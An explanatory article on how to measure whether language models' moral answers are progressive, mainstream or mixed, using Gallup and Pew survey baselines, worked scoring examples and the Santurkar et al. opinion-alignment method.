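# Progressive and Mainstream Moral Views in Language Models: How to Measure the Mix

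## What makes a model's moral view progressive, mainstream or mixed

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users can ask them about abortion, assisted dying or the treatment of animals. The replies often take a side or lean towards one. Political scientists, computer scientists and journalists have compared these replies with human political opinion, and most report that the models lean left. This finding matters for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable values, because it raises the question of whose values a model's answers resemble.

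Calling a model progressive compares its answers with the views of a group of people, so the label can change when either the answers or the group changes. The death penalty is an example. Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind several chatbots for The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, allowing 30 words per answer. The models of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. Two weeks later, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reported a national survey in which 66% of US adults favoured it for people convicted of murder, while 62% of liberal Democrats opposed it. The two models therefore gave a minority answer compared with US adults as a whole, but the majority answer compared with liberal Democrats. The same answer would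 also be mainstream in a country where most people oppose the death penalty.

The baseline population is the group of people whose recorded opinions are compared with the model's answers. The mainstream view on an issue is the answer that a majority of that population gives at a stated date or, if there is no majority, the most common answer. The progressive view is the typical answer among the people whom a survey classes as most liberal on social and moral questions. "Progressive" is a neutral description here. A model has a mixed profile when its answers agree with the mainstream on some issues and only with progressives on others.

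A moral question helps show whether a model is progressive or mainstream only if progressives and the wider public disagree on the answer. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 83% of Americans in a May 2026 poll considered birth control morally acceptable, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. A model that approves of birth control could therefore be either progressive or mainstream, and a questionnaire full of such consensus items will make even a progressive model look mainstream.

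### What counts as the model's view

The simplest way to identify a model's moral view is to take a single reply. But a model normally picks each next word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs of the same question can end on different sides. Researchers can instead repeat the question many times and record the share of each answer, which gives an answer distribution. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) did this with nine models and 107 contentious issues, each phrased in neutral templates. In 222 of 575 pairings of a model with an issue (38.6%), at least 95% of the answers fell on one side, so a single reply would have been nearly as informative as the full distribution. For some others, a single reply would have been misleading. When asked whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president, for example, Claude Opus 4 divided evenly between yes and no.

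Many replies contain no verdict, so researchers look at which side the arguments favour. Schaul read each reply for left-leaning positions, right-leaning positions or both, and found both in more than 90% of the answers from Google's Gemini. The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer instead had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of replies from 24 models, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). One reply, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolishing the death penalty because it leaves no second chance. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and the raters saw it as left-leaning. Such ratings depend on the raters as well as the text, as Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did.

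Claude Opus 4 declined to take a stance on legal abortion in 37.8% of Triedman and Shmatikov's runs and on gun control in 83.3%. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reproduces a typical refusal, which describes abortion as a matter on which reasonable people disagree and offers information instead. Such a reply shouldn't be scored as the midpoint between left and right, because declining to answer is different from holding a centrist opinion. According to the discussion around *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique of Schaul's test on the forum LessWrong, even a score in the exact middle can come from opposite answers that cancel out, consistent centrism or equivocation. Leaving refusals out can also distort the results, since the remaining runs may not be typical of the model. It is safest to report refusals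 as a separate share.

### Why an assistant's answers need not match its training text

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict how a passage of text continues. Given a question about capital punishment, a base model may continue with an editorial, an argument in a web forum or a list of more questions, because its training text contains all of these. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. Human raters or another AI system score alternative replies, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies also write standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The default answer is the one the assistant gives, with this training and these instructions, when the prompt gives it no role, identity or political instruction.

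A model's default answer is not an average of what people have written, partly because the training text is not a representative sample of the public. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points to the weight of Wikipedia and of Reddit, whose users lean left. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that training data tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people.

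Post-training also shapes a model's moral views. If six in ten relevant passages in the training text favoured the death penalty, a base model that imitated them perfectly would favour it in about six runs out of ten. Post-training instead rewards replies that raters prefer, so a slight but steady preference among the raters can turn a divided set of answers into a nearly unanimous one. This may partly explain why so many of the answer distributions in *MillStone* are at 95% or above, although the study did not test this.

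There is evidence that both stages have an influence. Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that base models were relatively unbiased and their post-trained versions leaned left. They also cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, who shifted models' answers by training them on politically one-sided text. Post-training can also push answers to the right. The New York Times compared the May and July 2025 versions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and found that its answers had moved to the right on more than half of a set of political questions. The Brookings researchers think further training is the most likely cause.

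### Three meanings of "progressive"

In much of the literature, "progressive" means a position towards the left end of a scale. The Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two popular quizzes, the 62-question Political Compass Test and an earlier, 16-question version of Pew's typology quiz. Each quiz converts the answers into a position on one or more scales, and the meaning of that position depends on who chose the questions. Grok scored clearly further right on the Political Compass Test than in earlier testing, and came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

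"Progressive" can also mean belonging to a group that a survey has identified. In *Leftward Progressives*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) asked 10,357 US adults 30 questions about values and politics, then sorted them into nine groups using cluster analysis, a statistical technique that puts people with similar answers together. The group they named Leftward Progressives makes up 7% of adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026). The most similar group, the Loyal Liberals, makes up 11%. Both groups support legal abortion almost unanimously, but 77% of Leftward Progressives are very or extremely comfortable with transgender athletes on teams that do not match their sex at birth, compared with 28% of Loyal Liberals. A model that expresses such comfort agrees with a small group rather than with liberals in general, and a left-right score cannot show this difference.

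Lastly, "progressive" can mean favouring the direction moral opinion has recently moved. For instance, acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose for two decades, and someone who welcomed the change early was progressive in this sense.

The three meanings pick out the same answer on many issues, but not on medical testing on animals. According to Gallup, almost two-thirds of Americans found such testing acceptable in 2001. Acceptance has fallen steadily since, and younger adults are now less accepting than their elders, so opposition is clearly progressive in the sense of recent moral change. It is only weakly associated with the left. The Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets* reports that 51% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats accept such testing. Opposition is also the mainstream view, since 48% of all adults call testing wrong and 45%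 call it acceptable, though that margin is too small to rely on. The meanings also conflict on fur clothing. Democrats accept it far less than Republicans do, but acceptance has risen among young adults, who are now the most accepting age group. A model that condemns fur therefore takes the position more common on the left but goes against the generational trend.

The direction of change is a poor basis for measurement because it depends on the starting year. Fewer Americans find changing one's gender morally acceptable today than in 2021, so over that period opinion has moved away from the people whom most observers call progressive. Membership of a survey-defined group is the firmest meaning of "progressive" because the survey has a date and a published list of questions, and the group has a known size. The definition of the progressive view given above uses this meaning.

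### Three kinds of mix

A model's answers can be mixed across issues. For example, a model might side with liberal Democrats against the majority by opposing the death penalty, but agree with nearly everyone in condemning adultery, which only 7% of Americans find acceptable. Its profile would be fully mixed if it also agreed with the majority on several issues where progressives dissent.

A model's answers can also be mixed within one issue when the question is repeated, as Claude Opus 4's were on Reagan. The Brookings researchers put each question three times to Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social media site Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, and its answers differed on 42.5% of the questions. An even split might reflect a divided public or just instability, and the split alone isn't enough to determine which. The Brookings researchers kept only the most frequent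 answer, which hides the split, and they acknowledged this as a limitation.

In the third kind of mix, a model's answers differ between question formats. On both Brookings quizzes, where Arya had to choose from listed options, it was the most conservative chatbot or landed in the most conservative category. In Schaul's test, where it wrote short answers, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. The questions also differed, and perhaps the version of the model, so format alone cannot explain the contrast. Triedman and Shmatikov made a cleaner comparison and found that Claude refused much less often once the prompt contained any arguments, even perfectly balanced ones. *MillStone* also summarises earlier research with conflicting results. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that answers change with small alterations of the prompt and with the switch from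 multiple choice to open response, whereas Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases and question types, at times more so than people. Models' judgements of concrete situations can also conflict with the abstract principles they endorse, according to work by Nunes and colleagues cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).

A mix across issues reflects the content of a model's answers. The other two kinds of mix may instead result from how the answers were measured. Researchers cannot distinguish the three kinds if they ask every question only once, in one format.

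### Moral questions, economic questions and questions of fact

Whether the state may execute a murderer is a moral question, while whether executions deter murder is a factual one. People separate the two better than many tests of models do. In the Pew survey, 68% of adults called the death penalty morally justified for a crime like murder, and 59% said it does not deter serious crime. A model's reply that the death penalty does not deter serious crime therefore matches the view of most Americans, but a coder who counts arguments may well classify it as left-leaning. Factual answers can also be checked against evidence, so a model that departs from majority opinion on a factual question may be right. Hall told Schaul that most political questions require taking the facts and then adding one's values.

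Economic views are separate from moral ones. OpenAI's model gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to Schaul's questions, but these included questions on higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the electoral college. The figure therefore describes the model's politics in general and can't show its moral views. People's economic and moral views don't reliably match either. Of the group that Kiley and colleagues call the Left-Out Left, 81% consider the US economic system unfair, slightly more than among Loyal Liberals, but only 8% are comfortable with transgender athletes on teams that do not match their sex at birth. In the Unconventional Right, 34% consider the system unfair, but 56% want abortion legal in all or most cases.

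A single left-right score adds economic and moral answers together. If each left-leaning answer counts as −1 and each right-leaning answer as +1, a model that answers left on five economic questions and right on five moral ones scores zero. So does a model that presents both sides on all ten. Some researchers use two scales for this reason. A Danish team, whose work appears in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), placed chatbots on an economic axis and a separate libertarian-authoritarian axis. This keeps economic views separate but still averages over moral issues, so a mixed moral profile is visible only when results are reported issue by issue.

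### The four choices behind every result

Anyone measuring a model's moral views has to choose the questions, the answer format, the baseline population and the distance measure.

The wording of a question determines which human data are available for comparison. Hall and his colleagues asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead uses "Do you favor or oppose the death penalty for persons convicted of murder?", a wording with polling data going back to 1972. Gallup asks whether the death penalty is morally acceptable, and 52% of Americans said in May 2026 that it is. Two months later, 66% told Pew that they favour it. The two polls differ in more than their wording, but a model that opposes the death penalty will look further from the public when compared with Pew's figure than with Gallup's.

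The question format determines which answers a model can give. In a forced choice, it must pick one of the listed options, and the Brookings researchers repeated this instruction up to five times when a chatbot didn't choose. Most chose after one or two reminders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option but added that the choice was arbitrary, and it is unclear what such an answer measures. Open questions avoid this problem, but a person or program has to classify the replies. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) sorts them into five categories, from strong endorsement to strong rejection. The neutral category in the middle covers both replies that avoid judgement and replies that weigh the arguments without choosing.

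The baseline population can be all adults in a country, one party, a survey-defined group such as the Leftward Progressives, or people in many countries. As the earlier death penalty example showed, how a view is classified depends heavily on this choice.

Finally, the distance measure turns the comparison into a number. The crudest measure is whether the model's most frequent answer matches the majority's. Others compare the model's full distribution of answers with the population's. For example, a model that answers in favour of the death penalty in every run and one that does so in six runs out of ten both match the majority of US adults. Measured by shares, the first is 34 percentage points away from US adults and the second is six.

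## Which people to compare a model with

The easiest baseline to find is a national sample of adults, because pollsters survey one every few weeks. Researchers can also compare a model with registered voters, one party's supporters, the model's users, the people who rated its replies during post-training, or adults worldwide. In choosing a group, they make an assumption about whose opinions matter for the comparison. Whether a model should agree with any of these groups is a separate question of value alignment.

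### What each baseline assumes

A national sample counts every adult in one country equally, whether they are an activist or have barely thought about the question. Pew Research Center places 9% of US adults in the Tuned-Out Middle, a politically divided group with exceptionally little interest in politics. Using a single country is also hard to justify for a chatbot with users in many countries.

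A sample of voters leaves out adults who don't take part in elections. In May 2026, pollsters for Fox News (2026) drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file, so nobody outside the file could be selected. This affects moral questions because politically active people are not typical. The four most ideological groups in Pew's typology make up 38% of the public and are more likely to vote than the rest, so a sample of actual voters should contain a smaller share of people with mixed views than a sample of all adults.

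Comparing a model with a party's supporters assumes that party tracks moral opinion, which it does only roughly. According to Pew, about 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican have values that put them in a group left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats fall in groups right of centre. Who counts as a supporter also depends on the pollster, since Pew usually includes independents who lean towards a party, while Gallup reports independents separately. Independents' views do not always fall between those of the two parties. For example, 27% of independents accept polygamy, compared with 17% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans.

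The model's users are the natural baseline for claims about whether a chatbot resembles the people it serves. But Gallup's (2026) published tables break answers down by gender, race, age, education, party and income, not by chatbot use, so a researcher would have to estimate what users think, and that estimate could easily change the result. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, 57% call changing one's gender morally acceptable, compared with 24% of those aged 55 and over. If most of a chatbot's users were under 35, acceptance could be the mainstream view among them but a minority view among all adults.

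Comparing a model with its raters is more useful for explaining where the model's views came from than for judging how representative those views are. The comparison assumes that raters' scores reflect their own opinions, but raters may instead be following a company's written instructions or rewarding clear prose. Who the raters are could still matter, because moral views differ by education. In the US, 51% of college graduates consider changing one's gender acceptable, compared with 26% of people who went no further than high school.

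Using the world's adults as the baseline removes the bias towards one country, but it requires a choice about how to weight countries. Counting every person equally lets India and China dominate the result, while counting every country equally gives one Icelander as much influence as several thousand Indians. The World Values Survey, which questions people in dozens of countries, is the usual source for such comparisons.

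### Gallup's poll of May 2026

Gallup has asked Americans about the morality of a list of behaviours every May since 2001. In the latest round, it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone between 1 and 17 May 2026. The list now has 20 behaviours, and roughly 750 respondents were asked about each one.

Gallup found that most people accept nine of them. Birth control ranks highest, followed by divorce (74%), sex between unmarried people (65%), gay or lesbian relations (62%), research on stem cells from human embryos (59%), having a baby outside marriage (58%), gambling and fur clothing (57% each), and the death penalty, which only a narrow majority accepts. Opinion is split on abortion (49% accept it and 41% call it wrong), doctor-assisted suicide (49% to 45%) and medical testing on animals (45% to 48%). Most people reject the remaining eight, including changing one's gender (38% accept it), polygamy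 (19%) and extramarital affairs.

Democrats are significantly more accepting than Republicans on 14 of the 20 issues. The widest gaps are 55 points, on abortion (73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans) and on changing one's gender (60% and 5%). The next widest is 46 points, on gay or lesbian relations. Republicans are more accepting of the death penalty by 43 points, of wearing fur by 23 and of animal testing by eight.

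Acceptance fell significantly, by six to nine points, on five of the 20 issues between 2025 and 2026: birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals. None of these is among the issues that divide the parties most, where the gaps narrowed slightly. In Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025), the gap was 62 points on changing one's gender and 58 on abortion. The gap on changing one's gender narrowed because acceptance fell by 11 points among Democrats but by only four among Republicans, whose acceptance was already so low that it had little room to fall.

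### An invented model scored against three groups

Suppose a model calls gay or lesbian relations, abortion, doctor-assisted suicide and changing one's gender morally acceptable, and calls the death penalty, medical testing on animals, polygamy and extramarital affairs morally wrong. The table below compares its answers with the share of each group that finds each behaviour acceptable in Gallup's 2026 poll. The party figures on abortion, the death penalty, animal testing and affairs come from the Miami Herald's account of Gallup's tables. For doctor-assisted suicide, Gallup gives the 2026 party gap only as between 24 and 38 points, so the two party cells use its 2025 finding that a majority of Democrats but fewer than half of Republicans accept it.

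| Behaviour | Invented model | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | acceptable | 62% | 81% | 35% |
| Abortion | acceptable | 49% | 73% | 18% |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | acceptable | 49% | over half | under half |
| Changing one's gender | acceptable | 38% | 60% | 5% |
| Death penalty | wrong | 52% | 33% | 76% |
| Medical testing on animals | wrong | 45% | 43% | 51% |
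| Polygamy | wrong | 19% | 17% | 7% |
| Extramarital affairs | wrong | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| **Agreement with the most common answer** | | **6 of 8** | **8 of 8** | **2 of 8** |

Whether the model's moral views look mixed depends on the comparison group. All eight of its answers match those of Democrats, so its profile is not mixed when they are the baseline. It is mixed when the baseline is all adults, because the model agrees with the wider public on most questions but sides with Democrats against it on changing one's gender and on the death penalty. The model matches Republicans only on polygamy and affairs, where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

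The score of six is less secure than it looks. Gallup puts the margin of error for each behaviour at about five percentage points, but that margin applies to a single share. The lead of one answer over another has a larger one, because a respondent who switches sides lowers one share and raises the other. For shares *p* and *q* in the same sample, the 95% margin on the lead is about

1.96 × √[(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*]

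where *n* is the effective sample size. A five-point margin on a single share corresponds to an *n* of about 384, fewer than the 750 people who answered, because weighting the sample to match the population costs precision. With *p* = 0.49 and *q* = 0.45, the figures for doctor-assisted suicide, the margin on the lead comes to nearly 10 points, and the lead itself is four.

The three-point lead on animal testing is also well within its margin of error, and the eight-point lead on abortion is just barely within its own. If the public leaned the other way on all three, the model's score would drop from six to three. The abortion lead is the most likely of the three to be real, since Gallup (2024) found a much larger lead for acceptance two years earlier, 54% to 37%. The party columns are even less precise. If each party supplied about a third of the respondents, the margin of error on a single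 percentage would be almost nine points, which is too wide to establish what either party's majority thinks of animal testing.

### How a baseline moves

In 2025, 53% of Americans accepted doctor-assisted suicide, so a model that also accepted it agreed with a majority. A year later the figure was 49%, and the same model, unchanged, no longer agreed with a majority. It still holds the mainstream view as defined above, since acceptance remains the most common answer, but a researcher who counts only outright majorities would record a move away from the public. Public opinion may not have changed either, because Gallup does not list the four-point fall among its five significant changes, and sampling error alone could have produced it.

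Having a baby outside marriage is a firmer example. In 2025, majorities of both parties accepted it. Acceptance among all adults then fell nine points, and in 2026, 44% of Republicans accepted it (Arnold, 2026, *Gallup poll*). A model that accepts it still agrees with most adults and with 76% of Democrats, but no longer with most Republicans.

A baseline can reverse over longer periods. From 2001 to 2007, more Americans called gay relations wrong than called them acceptable. The two views were tied at 48% in 2008, and acceptance passed 50% in 2010. Gallup also changed its wording during those years, from "homosexual behavior" to "homosexual relations" and then to "gay or lesbian relations", which may explain some of the early rise. Acceptance peaked at 71% in 2022. Most of the fall since then has been among Republicans, whose acceptance dropped 21 points to 35%, according to Gallup's *U.S.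 Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). That puts Republican acceptance at 56% in 2022, so the invented model would have matched all three groups on this issue that year.

Public opinion moves in different directions on different issues. *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Bedard, 2026) reports that acceptance of the death penalty has fallen from 71% in 2006 to 52% now, which brings the public closer to the invented model. Acceptance of changing one's gender has also fallen, from 46% in 2021 to 38%, but this takes the public further from the model. A party's baseline can move even when nobody changes their mind, because people join and leave parties.

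A comparison between a model and a population needs the dates of both the model version and the survey. To find out whether a new version has shifted, researchers should compare the old and new versions with the same survey results. Otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from a change in the public.

### "Acceptable" and "should be legal"

Gallup's interviewers ask for a personal moral judgement, introducing the list with the words "Regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal". Many people accept a law that permits what they consider wrong, and the difference is large for abortion. The Public Religion Research Institute's *Americans’ Views on Abortion Legality in 2026* (2026) reports that 58% of Americans want abortion legal in all or most cases, whereas 49% told Gallup it is morally acceptable. Among Republicans, the figures are 37% and 18%. The two organisations also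 use different methods, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

Moral and legal questions about gay relations give almost the same result. In Gallup's May poll, 62% called such relations morally acceptable and 65% said the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Because the gap between moral and legal opinion differs from issue to issue, no fixed correction can turn one into the other.

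A party's position on assisted dying can depend on the question. In 2025, fewer than half of Republicans called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable. A year earlier, Gallup found that 61% of Republicans favoured legal euthanasia, described as a doctor ending a patient's life by painless means. Most groups were somewhat more willing to support euthanasia than to support a doctor helping a patient die by suicide. A model that called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable and favoured legal euthanasia would differ from most Republicans on the first question and agree with most of them on the second.

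Offering a third option also changes the results. In spring 2025, Pew let people answer that a behaviour is not a moral issue. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say medical aid in dying is morally permissible* (2026) reports that 29% chose that answer for patients ending their lives with a doctor's help, while 34% said this was morally acceptable and 35% said it was morally wrong. Gallup's interviewers don't offer that answer, though respondents can volunteer it, and only 1% did so for gay relations in 2026.

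If the most common answer counts as the mainstream view, "morally wrong" would be mainstream in Pew's survey by one point, although 63% of adults did not choose it. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 48% said morally wrong, more than chose either other answer, but the other two answers total 51% (the separate figures are rounded). Whether the invented model agrees with Republicans could therefore depend on how the researcher groups the options. The safest approach is to give the model the same options people had and compare all three shares.

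A majority that supports a practice can also split over its conditions. In April 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters who should have access to physician-assisted suicide. Of the three degrees of access, 32% chose limiting it to people with severe physical illnesses and less than six months to live, 25% chose extending it to people with severe physical or mental illness and no meaningful prospect of recovery, and 17% chose extending it to anyone able to state clearly a desire to die. A model that endorses assisted dying only for terminal patients could count as supportive on Gallup's question and as restrictive on this one.

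### Telephone and online surveys

The way a pollster contacts people can change the baseline as much as a few years of shifting opinion. Gallup interviews by telephone, while Pew Research Center now uses a mostly online panel. While switching from telephone to online surveys, Pew asked about the death penalty both ways at nearly the same times. In September 2019, 65% of the online sample favoured it, compared with 55% of the telephone sample. The figures were 62% and 53% in January 2020, and 65% and 52% in August 2020. Pew attributes this steady difference to the survey method.

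The survey method matters most for Democrats. In August 2020, 49% of them favoured the death penalty when surveyed online but only 32% by telephone, a difference of 17 points, compared with nine among Republicans. This helps to explain a discrepancy in the 2026 data. Gallup found that 33% of Democrats consider the death penalty morally acceptable, while two months later Pew found that 55% of Democrats and Democratic leaners consider it morally justified when someone commits a crime like murder. The method is only part of the explanation, because Pew's question names a grave crime and its group includes leaners. Comparing the invented model's answer on the death penalty with Pew's figure instead of Gallup's would lower its score with Democrats from eight out of eight to seven.

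A model gives written answers, so it resembles an online respondent more than someone talking to an interviewer. This is a modest reason to prefer online surveys. A stronger precaution is to repeat the comparison with a second pollster's data and check whether the model gets the same label.

### Progressives are a small part of the left

Democrats are also too broad a group to define the progressive view. Pew's typology sorts people into narrower groups without using their party affiliation. The two groups furthest left, Leftward Progressives and Loyal Liberals, make up 17% of adults. Two strongly conservative groups on the right make up 21%. The remaining 62% fall into five groups with mixed values.

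The groups on the left barely differ on abortion. Kiley and colleagues report that nearly everyone in the two leftmost groups wants it legal in all or most cases, as do 83% of the Left-Out Left. Even among the Pragmatic and Polite Right, 51% agree. A model that supports legal abortion could therefore match almost any group except the two most conservative.

Questions about gender identity distinguish them better. Some 92% of Leftward Progressives are very or extremely comfortable with people using the pronouns "they/them", compared with 69% of Loyal Liberals, and the question about transgender athletes described earlier divides the two groups much more sharply. Leftward Progressives also differ from the other groups on wealth. They are the only group in which a majority (63%) calls being extremely rich morally wrong, and 82% of them think it is bad for the country that some people have fortunes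 of a billion dollars or more, compared with 30% of the general public. A questionnaire that covered only sex, death and punishment would miss this part of progressive morality.

The group is also unusual in its age, religion and internet use. About eight in ten are under 50, 63% have no religious affiliation and 61% say they are online almost constantly. If people who are always online write a large share of the text that models learn from, a model might overrepresent this group's views relative to its 7% share of the population. Pew's survey cannot test that because it covers people, not training text.

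One weakness of the typology as a moral baseline is that its 30 questions are mainly political. Pew's profile of Leftward Progressives covers abortion, gender and wealth in detail but gives no figures on assisted suicide, polygamy or animal testing. It supports a reasonable judgement on two of the eight behaviours in the worked example, abortion and changing one's gender. For the other six, the model has to be compared with either a party, which is too broad, or people who call themselves liberal, if a pollster publishes that breakdown. Pew publishes it for assisted dying, which 55% of liberal Democrats but only 34% of conservative and moderate Democrats rated "morally acceptable".

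### A majority view that nobody holds

A model could agree with the majority on every issue and still hold a combination of views that no person holds. Suppose three people answer three yes-or-no questions. Ann says yes, yes, no. Ben says yes, no, yes. Cara says no, yes, yes. The majority answer to each question is yes, but nobody said yes to all three, and each person agrees with the majority on only two. A model that always says yes agrees with the majority on all three, so by this measure it is more mainstream than any member of the population.

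Something similar can happen with Gallup's figures. Nearly everybody agrees about polygamy and affairs, so this example uses only the other six behaviours. The most common answers are that gay relations, abortion, assisted suicide and the death penalty are acceptable, and that changing one's gender and animal testing are wrong. At most 48% of adults can hold all six views, because only 48% think animal testing is wrong. If people's answers to the six questions were unrelated, about 2% would hold all six views (0.62 × 0.49 × 0.49 × 0.57 × 0.52 × 0.48).

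People's answers to different questions are correlated, so the true share could be higher or lower than that, and we can't work it out from national totals. Some of the combinations do exist. The Order and Opportunity Left is the largest group in Pew's typology, with 18% of adults. In this group, 70% want abortion legal in all or most cases, but only 7% are comfortable with transgender athletes on teams that do not match their sex at birth.

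The totals are enough to calculate how often the average American adult holds the mainstream view, meaning the public's most common answer. Adding the shares who gave that answer to each of the six contested questions (0.62 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.57 + 0.52 + 0.48) gives 3.17, so the average adult holds the mainstream view on about three of them. This is true whether or not people's answers to different questions are correlated. The invented model holds the mainstream view on four, so it departs from the mainstream less often than the average adult does.

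A model's agreement score means little until researchers calculate the same score for people. If they have each respondent's answers, rather than only published totals, they can score each person and see where the model falls among them. They can also check whether anyone in the sample shares all of the model's views and, if so, which group those people belong to.

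## Opinion polls of one country put to models

Pollsters such as Pew Research Center record each respondent's age, party, religion and income along with their answers. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and calculate which group's answers are closest to the model's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method. The nine models it tested are long out of date, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use its measure.

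### From a poll question to a score

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. The topics ranged from abortion to automation. For each question, they calculated the share of respondents who chose each option, both overall and within 60 groups, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over.

Next, to get each model's answer distribution, they showed the model a question and its lettered options, with no other context, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. Suppose A gets a probability of 0.35, B 0.10, C 0.05 and D 0, and the remaining 0.50 goes to words that aren't options. Ignoring those words and rescaling the rest gives 70% for A, 20% for B, 10% for C and 0% for D. One pass through the model gives these shares exactly, while repeated runs would only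 estimate them.

The last step is to compare the model's shares with those of each group. Poll options often form a scale, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should count for less than a complete reversal. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the scale that would turn one set of shares into the other. For *n* ordered options, the score on one question is

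1 − (|*M*₁ − *P*₁| + |*M*₂ − *P*₂| + … + |*M*ₙ₋₁ − *P*ₙ₋₁|) / (*n* − 1)

where *M*ₖ is the share of the model's answers that fall within the first *k* options and *P*ₖ is the same share for people. A score of 1 means that the two sets of shares are identical, and 0 means that they lie at opposite ends of the scale. The model's overall score with a group is the average over all questions.

Suppose people split 20/30/30/20 across four options and a model splits 70/20/10/0. The cumulative shares are 20%, 50% and 80% for the people and 70%, 90% and 100% for the model. The gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 1.1. Dividing by three gives 0.37, and subtracting that from 1 gives the model a score of 0.63. The table also compares two other invented models with the same people.

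| Who answers | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model that favours option 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Model that always picks option 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.97 |

The model that always picks the second option scores higher than the first model, although it shows none of the diversity in people's answers. The random model comes close to a perfect score without expressing any view. A high score therefore can't prove that a model shares a population's opinions. Low scores are also hard to interpret. No set of answers can score below 0.5 against these people, so a score of 0.70 does not mean 70% agreement.

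On a yes-or-no question, the score is one minus the difference in shares. The two models in the earlier death penalty example, which were 34 and 6 percentage points away from US adults, would score 0.66 and 0.94.

### What post-training changed

Four of the nine models appeared to be base models, and the companies had trained the other five further with human feedback or similar methods. *The Politics of Language Models*, a summary of the research, reports that OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.791 against the US public as a whole. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.700. The average demographic group scored 0.949, and even the least typical group scored 0.865, higher than any of the nine models.

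This comparison favours the groups because the answers of a group's many members are spread across the options much as the nation's are, whereas text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. A single person would also score low. In the worked example, a person who chose one of the middle options scores 0.70 against their own population and anyone else scores 0.50, for an average of 0.62.

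Santurkar and colleagues also broke the scores down by political ideology:

| Group of US adults | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model was about as close to liberals as to conservatives, and closest to moderates. The post-trained model scored lower with every group, but its scores fell least with liberals, and it ended up closest to them. This supports the common summary that post-training moved models to the left. The loss of diversity probably explains much of the general fall, while the smaller fall with liberals is better evidence of a change in political direction. The comparison is rough because the companies did not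 publish full descriptions of how they trained their models.

To separate the two effects, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answer until it dominated the distribution. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%, but real Democrats are less unanimous. A researcher who looked only at the most common answers would have called the model highly representative of Democrats.

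OpenAI's base models most resembled people with lower incomes, while its post-trained models most resembled people who were wealthier and better educated. The raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper were mostly young and college-educated, and hardly any were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. This is consistent with raters passing on their views, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that details of the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. AI21 Labs' post-trained model stayed much closer to the base models' pattern, so human feedback doesn't always produce a large shift.

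Even the post-trained models had a mixed profile. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall, but closest to conservatives on religion. For traits such as ideology, income and religion, Santurkar and colleagues calculated how often the group closest to a model on a topic was also the closest overall. Across 23 topics, text-davinci-003 averaged 57.5%. This figure probably overstates the mix, because the closest group can be only slightly closer than the next. The liberal and very liberal scores in the table differ by only 0.010, so a few questions could reverse their order.

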